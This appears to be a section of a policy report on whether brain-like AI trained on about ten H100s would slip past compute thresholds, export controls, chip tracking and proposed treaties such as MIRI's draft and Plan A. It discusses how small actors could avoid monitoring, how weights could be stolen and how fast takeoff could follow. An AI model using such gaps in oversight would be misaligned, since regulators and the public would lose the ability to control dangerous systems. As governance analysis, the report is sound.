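Today, having enough chips does not guarantee a good model. Pilz and colleagues describe large training runs as a difficult engineering problem that requires talented people, and leading companies increasingly keep their solutions to themselves. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks it or another team discovers it independently.

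Brain-like AI might need less of this expertise. A training run on ten H100s avoids the problem of keeping tens of thousands of chips working together. Byrnes also thinks a small team could find the remaining settings, such as the network's layout, by trial and error. That is a guess about an algorithm nobody has seen. If it is wrong, the number of actors able to build such AI could be far below tens of thousands, even if computing were free.

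Data would be a smaller obstacle if the AI learned as efficiently as a person, because a childhood's worth of books and videos is easy to collect. Good virtual worlds for the AI to practise in might be harder to get. Pilz and colleagues point out that exclusive access to high-quality data could give a developer a large advantage, but that better algorithms tend to reduce how much data everyone needs.

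Secrecy could keep the number of actors small for a while. The researchers Byrnes worries about most work on small experimental models and publish their papers and code, so many of the ingredients would probably be public before anyone combined them. A group that made the last step in private could still withhold it, unless a rival was about to make the same step. (Whether governments could restrict publication is a separate question.)

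The trained model itself could also leak. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A small model would be easier to steal because it could be copied faster. Byrnes first estimated that a brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, which would take about 17 minutes to copy at 100 megabits a second. The estimate was later corrected to 100 gigabytes, which would take a little over two hours. A language model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than four and a half days at the same speed.

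### How quickly abilities spread now

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how long today's leaders keep an ability to themselves. Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 for research and commercial use in July 2023, and Pilz and colleagues stress that nobody can undo such a release. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models by only months.

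The lag behind the best models in existence is longer, because leading companies also have models they have not released. A lag of months is still much shorter than the three to six years in the start-up example. Small groups can download the best open-weight models instead of training their own. The short lag doesn't mean that they could train such models themselves, because the developers of those models have far bigger budgets than the start-up's $200,000.

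Distillation may explain part of the short lag, and OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

American companies could lengthen their short lead by blocking distillation, but they would gain little time if their followers keep up mainly through their own research.

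Many people use advanced AI by buying tokens from a company that runs the model, without training or downloading anything. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that the price of tokens plunged in 2026 while the price of renting GPUs rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying tokens gives a customer much less freedom than having the model's parameters, because the seller can refuse dangerous requests and close the account.

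If Byrnes is right that nobody will release brain-like AI before it is superintelligent, rivals will have no outputs to distil and no parameters to download, so a developer that kept its algorithm secret could stay ahead for longer than leading developers do today. But if someone leaked a clear description of the algorithm, any competent group with ten H100s could train its own version in about two weeks.

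## What would happen to rules based on training compute?

European Union law presumes that an AI model is among the most capable in the world if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which triggers the law's strictest duties for AI models. Ten H100s at full speed would need more than 30 years to do that much computation. If they could train general AI in two weeks, as Byrnes expects, the training run would use about an 800th of the threshold.

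### Why regulators count computation

Compute governance means rules that work through chips, data centres or the amount of computation used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is practical. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. A chip's owner can stop others from using it, and regulators can count both chips and operations. Very few companies make the most advanced chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

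Algorithms are much harder to control because anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start training, which lets a regulator step in before a dangerous model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that a cloud company can check a customer's compute figure without seeing the model's design or data. A high threshold also spares small firms, which can't afford that much compute.

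All of this assumes that dangerous abilities take a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues say that compute governance works better when an ability needs a lot of computation, when computation is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They saw these conditions weakening slowly as algorithms and chips improved. Byrnes's version of brain-like AI would remove the need for both a lot of computation and a large data centre in one step. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, but Byrnes thinks that kind of hardware will be enough for brain-like AI.

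### The rules at the end of 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

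The Commission's guidelines also use a threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model above it normally qualifies if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer then has lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. A draft of the guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

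Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments in 2026 delayed some other parts of the Act, but not the rules for general-purpose models.

The Act also requires the Commission to update its thresholds when technology makes this necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, even though tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on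 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10²⁵.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers of these models must report safety incidents, and the law protects employees who report certain risks. Most other duties, including publishing a plan for managing severe risks, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

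New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, it covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original version also required the computation to have cost more than $100 million.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

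Export controls limit who can buy the chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it has changed the details several times. The 2023 version covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and Nvidia responded by selling a slightly slower card in China.

### Which training runs would the thresholds catch?

The table compares the thresholds with Byrnes's guess that brain-like AI would need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and with the three values for a human lifetime of learning.

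| Threshold | Byrnes's guess (2 × 10²² FLOP) | Lifetime, low value (10²³) | Lifetime, middle value (10²⁴) | Lifetime, high value (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, sign of a general-purpose model (10²³) | Misses | Borderline | Catches | Catches |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk (10²⁵) | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| California and New York (10²⁶) | Misses | Misses | Misses | Borderline |

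At the middle value, a developer in the EU would have to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, but the presumption of systemic risk would not apply. The American laws would not apply either, and might not apply even at the high value, because 20 years of learning, instead of 30, would take only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than their threshold. The EU's draft figure of 10²² would have covered a run of the size Byrnes predicts, but the final figure is five times the size of that run.

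If Greenblatt is right that the first brain-like systems could take 1,000 lifetimes of compute, they would exceed every threshold in the table at the middle value. Regulators would hear about the new method while it was still inefficient, if its developers followed the law.

The European Commission also has some discretion. It can treat a model below 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks, and can designate any general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, all of which might be small for brain-like AI. But they also include how well a model can learn new tasks, which would be brain-like AI's main strength. California's law gives regulators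 no such power. The state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them.

The Commission can only designate a model it knows about, and the AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into use. If Byrnes is right that nobody will release brain-like AI before it is superintelligent, the most dangerous period could fall entirely within this exemption. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment EU AI Act* argues that the Act applies once a company starts using a system internally. On that reading, the Act might cover a company that used the AI to work on its own products, but it would not cover a group that was only experimenting with it.

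Brain-like AI would also complicate these rules by continuing to learn while it worked. California's total includes the compute used for later modifications to a model, so it might include the compute used for learning on the job. It is unclear whether a court would count this, because the lawmakers were writing about models that developers train first and use afterwards. If it did count, then at the middle value, 10,000 copies that pooled everything they learned would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP about four months after deployment. A single copy would take about 3,000 years.

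### Could regulators just lower the threshold?

People criticised compute thresholds long before this problem came up. In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. In 2026, Claude models advanced the frontier while staying below California's threshold, which supports her criticism.

The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn attention to inference compute. A model can often do better if it computes for longer before answering, which makes its training compute a weaker guide to its abilities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a legal analysis of this and other gaps in the rules, warns that no single exchange rate between training and inference compute would suit every task, so a regulator could not simply add the two together.

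Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but none of these relationships is exact. They therefore want to use thresholds only as a first filter. A model that exceeds the threshold would get a closer look, and tests of what it can do would determine which safety measures it needs. Tests can't replace the threshold because regulators can't run them before the model exists.

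This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a closer look can clear them. It does less for dangerous models that use too little compute to reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler rely on regulators to revise the threshold to deal with those. They acknowledge that training compute will become less useful if something else replaces deep learning, but they expect the change to be gradual. Byrnes, however, expects brain-like AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, and the Commission has not changed its 10²⁵ threshold since the Act became law in 2024.

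Most of the pressure is also to raise thresholds. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. Heim and Koessler discuss a threshold that would adjust automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest training run. Based on GPT-6 Astra, that would be about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the EU's present figure. Such a threshold would rise with the compute used to train language models, which would put it further above the amount brain-like AI would need.

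A threshold low enough to catch Byrnes's ten H100s would have to be around 10²² FLOP. That is a tenth of the compute the Commission associates with models of about a billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Hobbyists could afford a run of that size, so the rule would apply to them as well as to university laboratories. Regulators would have to sort through an enormous number of harmless models to find a dangerous one, and its developer could easily stay silent. Heim and Koessler recognise a milder form of this dilemma, in which better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because less compute becomes dangerous, but also a reason to raise it, because it would otherwise cover more small developers.

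### What the rules would still do

Reporting duties would still help if a leading AI company found the algorithm. The largest companies already have to deal with regulators because of their language models, and California's whistleblower protections cover their employees. An engineer who saw alarming behavior in a small experiment would have some legal protection and an official to tell. These rules would not cover a start-up that had never trained a large model.

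Sastry and colleagues also discuss having cloud companies report large customers, but a customer who rented ten H100s for two weeks would look like thousands of others. A run on 1,000 GPUs, Cannell's estimate, would be easier to notice. But if it needed that many because of memory, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data and might do too few operations to reach any threshold. A report of the number of chips and the hours of use would describe that run better than a report of FLOP.

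Monitoring data centres would do little to detect training. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres in 2023 were in the size class of those used to train GPT-4, which probably draw more than 100 megawatts each. That is few enough to inspect, but ten H100s draw only about 7 kilowatts, roughly the same as a home charger for an electric car. *Foom & Doom 1* concludes that it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where all the giant data centres were and what code they ran.

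That seems too pessimistic about what happens after training. At the middle value, ten H100s can run ten minds, whereas a 100-megawatt site can run about 140,000. A government that knew what the big sites were running could notice if one switched to a new kind of AI and order its owner to stop. This would help a great deal if the danger came from a large number of copies, but much less if a few copies could design a pandemic disease or if the AI became superintelligent before anyone moved it to a larger site.

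Export controls would also no longer keep a country from building general AI if training took only ten H100s, but they would still limit how much work its AI could do. Smugglers already get controlled chips into China, and Chinese companies can also rent computing abroad. China has received about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, which would be about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 200,000 such training runs at once. The United States has received about seven times as much, so it could run about seven times as many copies of the AI.

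The rules might also change how soon someone finds the algorithm. Sastry and colleagues point out that extra scrutiny of large runs gives developers another reason to look for more efficient methods, although the commercial reasons are already very strong. Byrnes has a related worry about campaigns against language models. Researchers trying to replace these models can say they dislike them too and present their own work as the safer choice, though Byrnes considers it the most dangerous kind of AI research.

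Limits on the size of training runs could instead slow the search for a new algorithm, if the algorithm's advantage grows with scale as the transformer's did. Forethought suggests that at the scale of 2026 training runs, even a very badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could not overlook it for long. If only small runs were allowed, they might miss it for years.

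Limits on large training runs may not prevent brain-like AI. Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from people experimenting with small models, whom such limits would not affect. One proposed treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, which at the middle value is enough for a human lifetime of learning. A limit on the total number of chips a company could use would do more to slow AI agents searching for the breakthrough, since they might need to run thousands of small experiments at once.

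## What could governments do if modest compute were enough?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, gives the full text of a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also restrict research, because its drafters doubted that a cap would be enough. They think alternatives to deep learning would probably need far less computation, and admit that the treaty would not hold up if one of those alternatives succeeded.

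### Banning the research

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI, 2 × 10²² FLOP, falls in the middle band. The run would be illegal because a newly discovered algorithm would not be on the list, but inspectors would first have to learn about it. Members would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored building, and Byrnes thinks ten H100s would be enough, which is below that limit. The limit would work better if brain-like AI needs a lot of memory, because it also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. It would therefore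 cover the thousand GPUs that Cannell expects.

The agreement would therefore also limit what people may study. Governments would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and they could ban the most dangerous parts completely, so that nobody could fund, teach or publish that work. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with machine learning, but would let the coalition also restrict brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, if those fields seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

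Most of these measures have precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. Since 1951, US agencies have been able to order inventors not to publish or use their own inventions, and they have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. In 1975, biologists who met at Asilomar in California voluntarily gave up some experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful research, and governments could make AI researchers a similar offer.

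To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and track where people with relevant skills worked. They could also demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each of these inspections, so either could block an inspection in its own territory.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. Finding a small group would be much harder, because about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a project to replace deep learning might need only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. But they argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publishing the work would deter most of them.

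Byrnes thinks the breakthrough will come from open research, so a ban could slow the field considerably even if it missed a few secret projects. But *Foom & Doom 1* says that even if it were a good idea to regulate people who experiment with small models and post the results online, this is so unlikely to happen that discussing it is a waste of time.

Forethought suggests that a cap on training runs would make research bans less necessary. Scher and colleagues justify their ban partly by the estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, developers who obeyed the cap could match GPT-6 Astra, which used 900 times as much compute as the cap allows, in about six years. But much of the past fall came from improvements that depend on scale, and a cap would hold these back. At the 1.9-fold rate that Forethought's figures imply for runs of a fixed size,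 catching up would take more than ten years. (That rate comes from much smaller runs, so it is only a rough guide.)

This applies only to improvements in today's methods. It doesn't weaken the case for restricting research that could produce a new algorithm that works well on ten H100s.

### Should the ideas be secret or public?

A milder form of control limits only what leaves the country. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover running a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the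 final list takes effect. Under a similar American rule, a company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, even within the United States.

Controls like these could keep a company's secret algorithm from foreign rivals. But the Chinese draft exempts anything already published in papers or open-source releases, and the researchers who worry Byrnes publish most of their work. A government could drop that exemption, but then it would be restricting ordinary science.

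*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, recommends nearly the opposite. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published the scenario in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Computing power keeps growing, in data centres that both countries can inspect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says in Axios' *First look* that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the model's parameters).

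In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that openness would improve safety research, help outsiders notice dangerous practices, and let the public see what values a company was putting into its AIs. Plan A also relies on openness to slow algorithmic progress, because a company has less reason to race for a better method if its rivals will see it immediately. Governments could also agree to ban methods that looked unsafe.

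In a discussion with the AI Futures Project on LessWrong, one critic answered that open research would probably produce an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wants secrecy closer to what the United States has imposed on military radar and nuclear weapons. Only researchers with a security clearance could learn about advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. The United States and China would each constantly have officials in the other's laboratories. The critic notes that Google published the transformer, and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it.

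Kokotajlo was open to this if governments had the will and could limit the harm. He worried mainly that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the evidence that a system is safe. Another reader pointed out that if the two countries had officials in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn any highly efficient algorithm, and either could then run it in secret. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, and said the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

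Which side is right depends largely on how much compute the algorithm needs. If dangerous AI takes a giant data centre, publishing a better method does limited harm, because inspectors can watch the few sites able to use it. If ten H100s are enough, publishing the method comes close to publishing the AI. Plan A estimates that about two-thirds of new algorithmic knowledge would leak to secret projects under full openness, compared with about 14% if researchers lived and worked inside sealed data centres. It also accepts that a new kind of algorithm would reach any secret project as soon as someone discovered it, and that nobody could undo this.

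Byrnes sees no good choice between sharing how brain-like AI works and keeping it secret. If people learn how it works, takeoff will be even faster and nobody will have time to prepare. If the developers keep it secret, outsiders can't assess the danger, and few people can work on making the AI safe. Byrnes also rejects a ban on closed-source AI, because the ban would speed up takeoff and governments could not enforce it on a small group with a few chips.

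Secrecy would also harm science. A study of how synapses change could both help doctors treat brain diseases and supply a missing part of the algorithm, so an official would have to decide which mattered more. American courts have never settled whether the government may keep secret information that a private citizen produced. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

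Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence controlled by only one to ten people. This argument will convince only people who already expect superintelligence soon.

### Limiting the chips

Plan A depends on knowing where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes how inspectors would follow new chips from the few factories that make them and trace old ones through sales records and electricity use. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

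That estimate would not hold if someone found an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects. With such an algorithm, 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 300,000, would be enough to train 30,000 brain-like AIs at once. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can't make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A is meant to finish before ordinary progress makes such training possible, perhaps in a few decades, but if Byrnes is right, it could become possible as soon as someone works out the algorithm.

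Governments could also reduce the total number of chips. MIRI's draft would let the coalition cap yearly production. One commenter on Plan A proposes going much further by destroying a large share of existing GPUs, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. The commenter thinks that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years and that governments are much better at controlling physical objects than ideas. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial precedent, since it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

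Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he objected that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would matter much more in a world that had given up most of its chips. The commenter replied that most GPUs break after about five years, and that spies would probably find a project of that size.

A smaller stock of chips would limit how many copies of a brain-like AI could run, but would hardly affect who could train one. Destroying 99.9% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would still leave 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 2,000 simultaneous training runs using ten H100s each.

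Controls built into chips could help governments regulate smaller clusters. They might report a chip's activity, block certain work or let an inspector switch the chip off remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls strong enough to resist a hostile government would take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years. Meanwhile, inspectors could connect chips with slow cables, which would allow the chips to run today's models but not train them.

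The slow cables would be much less useful against brain-like AI. Ten H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so most of the traffic might stay inside a single server. The method also relies on a difference between training an AI and running it, and a brain-like AI would do both at once. A control that switched off unlicensed chips would avoid this problem, but the owner of every small cluster would need a licence.

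Nobody has a good plan for regulating AI on gaming PCs. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly so that the rules would affect very few individuals. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They would ban research partly because they expect better algorithms to eventually make those computers dangerous. Their draft would also let governments restrict work on consumer chips that are good at training AI.

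A government could still regulate sales of gaming cards. The United States has already restricted exports of the RTX 4090, and it could require new gaming cards to carry the same controls as data-centre chips. But the cards people already own would keep working for years, and some owners would have the time and skill to defeat the controls on new ones.

### How the plans compare

The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter option, Plan S, which would stop large-scale AI research completely. Its supporters hope it would gain more than 25 years. Critics usually object that the agreement would eventually collapse and the race would start again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. Supporters reply that the world may become more peaceful during a long pause, and that nobody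 could restart the race quickly without chip factories. Kokotajlo calls Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

Another commenter proposes "Plan A*", which would restrict the supply of computing power but let research on algorithms continue. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Forethought's analysis supports the idea. In Plan A, the largest training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035, and runs of that size would make better algorithms easier to notice while governments were trying to slow their discovery.

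| Proposal | Computing power | Research on algorithms | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Training capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, clusters above 16 H100s monitored | Dangerous work restricted or banned | Illegal for banned research |
| Plan A | Grows in inspected data centres | Slowed, with unsafe methods banned | Nearly everything except parameters |
| Plan S | No large-scale AI research | Mostly stopped | Not the main concern |
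| Plan A* | Supply heavily restricted | Continues, more slowly | Not the main concern |
| Plan A's critic | The less the better | Slowed through secrecy | Cleared researchers only |

Plan A, Plan S and Plan A* rely mainly on controlling large amounts of compute, so they would do little about a group with ten H100s. One reader agreed that Plan A mostly ignores this danger but thought that was the right choice, because about 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on scale. But that figure describes progress in language models, so it is weak evidence about a different kind of algorithm. MIRI's agreement and the critic's proposal address the danger directly, but they are the hardest to enforce and would restrict free speech the most.

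None of these plans is close to becoming law. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

### Watching companies and testing abilities

Governments could regulate the developer instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with rules that would apply to a company because of its characteristics, such as spending a lot on AI research. California's law already works partly this way, since most of its duties depend on a company's revenue. Under such a rule, regulators could oversee a small experiment inside OpenAI or Google even if it used almost no compute.

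Governments could station inspectors inside these companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators there and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and Byrnes expects takeoff to last two years at most.

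A start-up with ten H100s would fall outside both kinds of rule. The rules are still worth having, because a large company may well find the algorithm first. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. That would slow work on language models, but a fifth of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could still run 34,000 experiments at once, each on ten H100s. Evaluators inside the company would have a better chance of noticing if one of those experiments started to work.

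Limits on what an AI can do would not require measuring compute. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

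Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit would also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

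Arms treaties have successfully used numerical limits, such as the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974. But an AI's ability is far harder to measure than the size of an explosion, and perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, would be an especially poor choice for an AI that learned like a brain. Even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to predict text better than people do, so a brain-like AI could surpass every living scientist and still score worse than GPT-2.

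Tests of practical skills would be better, but Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning could fail a test and work out the answer later. Regulators could measure how fast it learns something new, which is closer to what makes it dangerous, but they would still need to know that the system existed.

### Preparing for the AI to arrive

Governments could also try to limit the damage, on the assumption that someone will build the AI. In August 2026, IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommended that the United States strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and pandemics as part of a plan for managing automated AI research. Agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already do some of this work. Strengthening these defences requires no treaty and would be useful even if the feared AI never appeared. It also doesn't depend on knowing who is training what, so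 it is one of the few options that work equally well whether a company or a group in a basement builds the AI.

Scher and colleagues object that attackers may have new AI before anyone has repaired the weak points, even where defenders would eventually win. If takeoff is as fast as Byrnes expects, most defences would have to be in place before anyone saw the threat. This is a good reason to start early, but defences built in advance might stop only the less capable attackers.

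IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead in AI so that it has more time and leverage to manage the risks. Its report recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, measures against distillation, and better protection of models from theft. If ten H100s were enough to catch up in brain-like AI, the chip controls would add little to the lead, which would depend on keeping the algorithm secret. Byrnes estimates that the lead would gain only months for safety work. A long secret lead would also concentrate power in one company or government, a danger that IFP raises.

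IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. IFP would slow only research that crossed a carefully chosen risk threshold, which would give companies a reason to move computing power from that research to serving customers or improving safety. Plan A's supporters answer that even under their slowdown, growth would be faster than any country has ever had. Neither argument is very relevant to brain-like AI. A rule that stopped only the search for it would leave today's models available, so the main loss would be whatever good the new AI might have done.

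*Foom & Doom 1* calls regulation and public outreach at best "slightly helpful" for delaying general AI. Byrnes puts more weight on working out how to make brain-like AI safe while it is still obscure, since researchers can already study the brain for clues about how such an AI would behave. Governments could pay for this work now, at little cost compared with a treaty. But research into what motivates a brain may also reveal something about how it learns, so funders would have to decide how much to publish.
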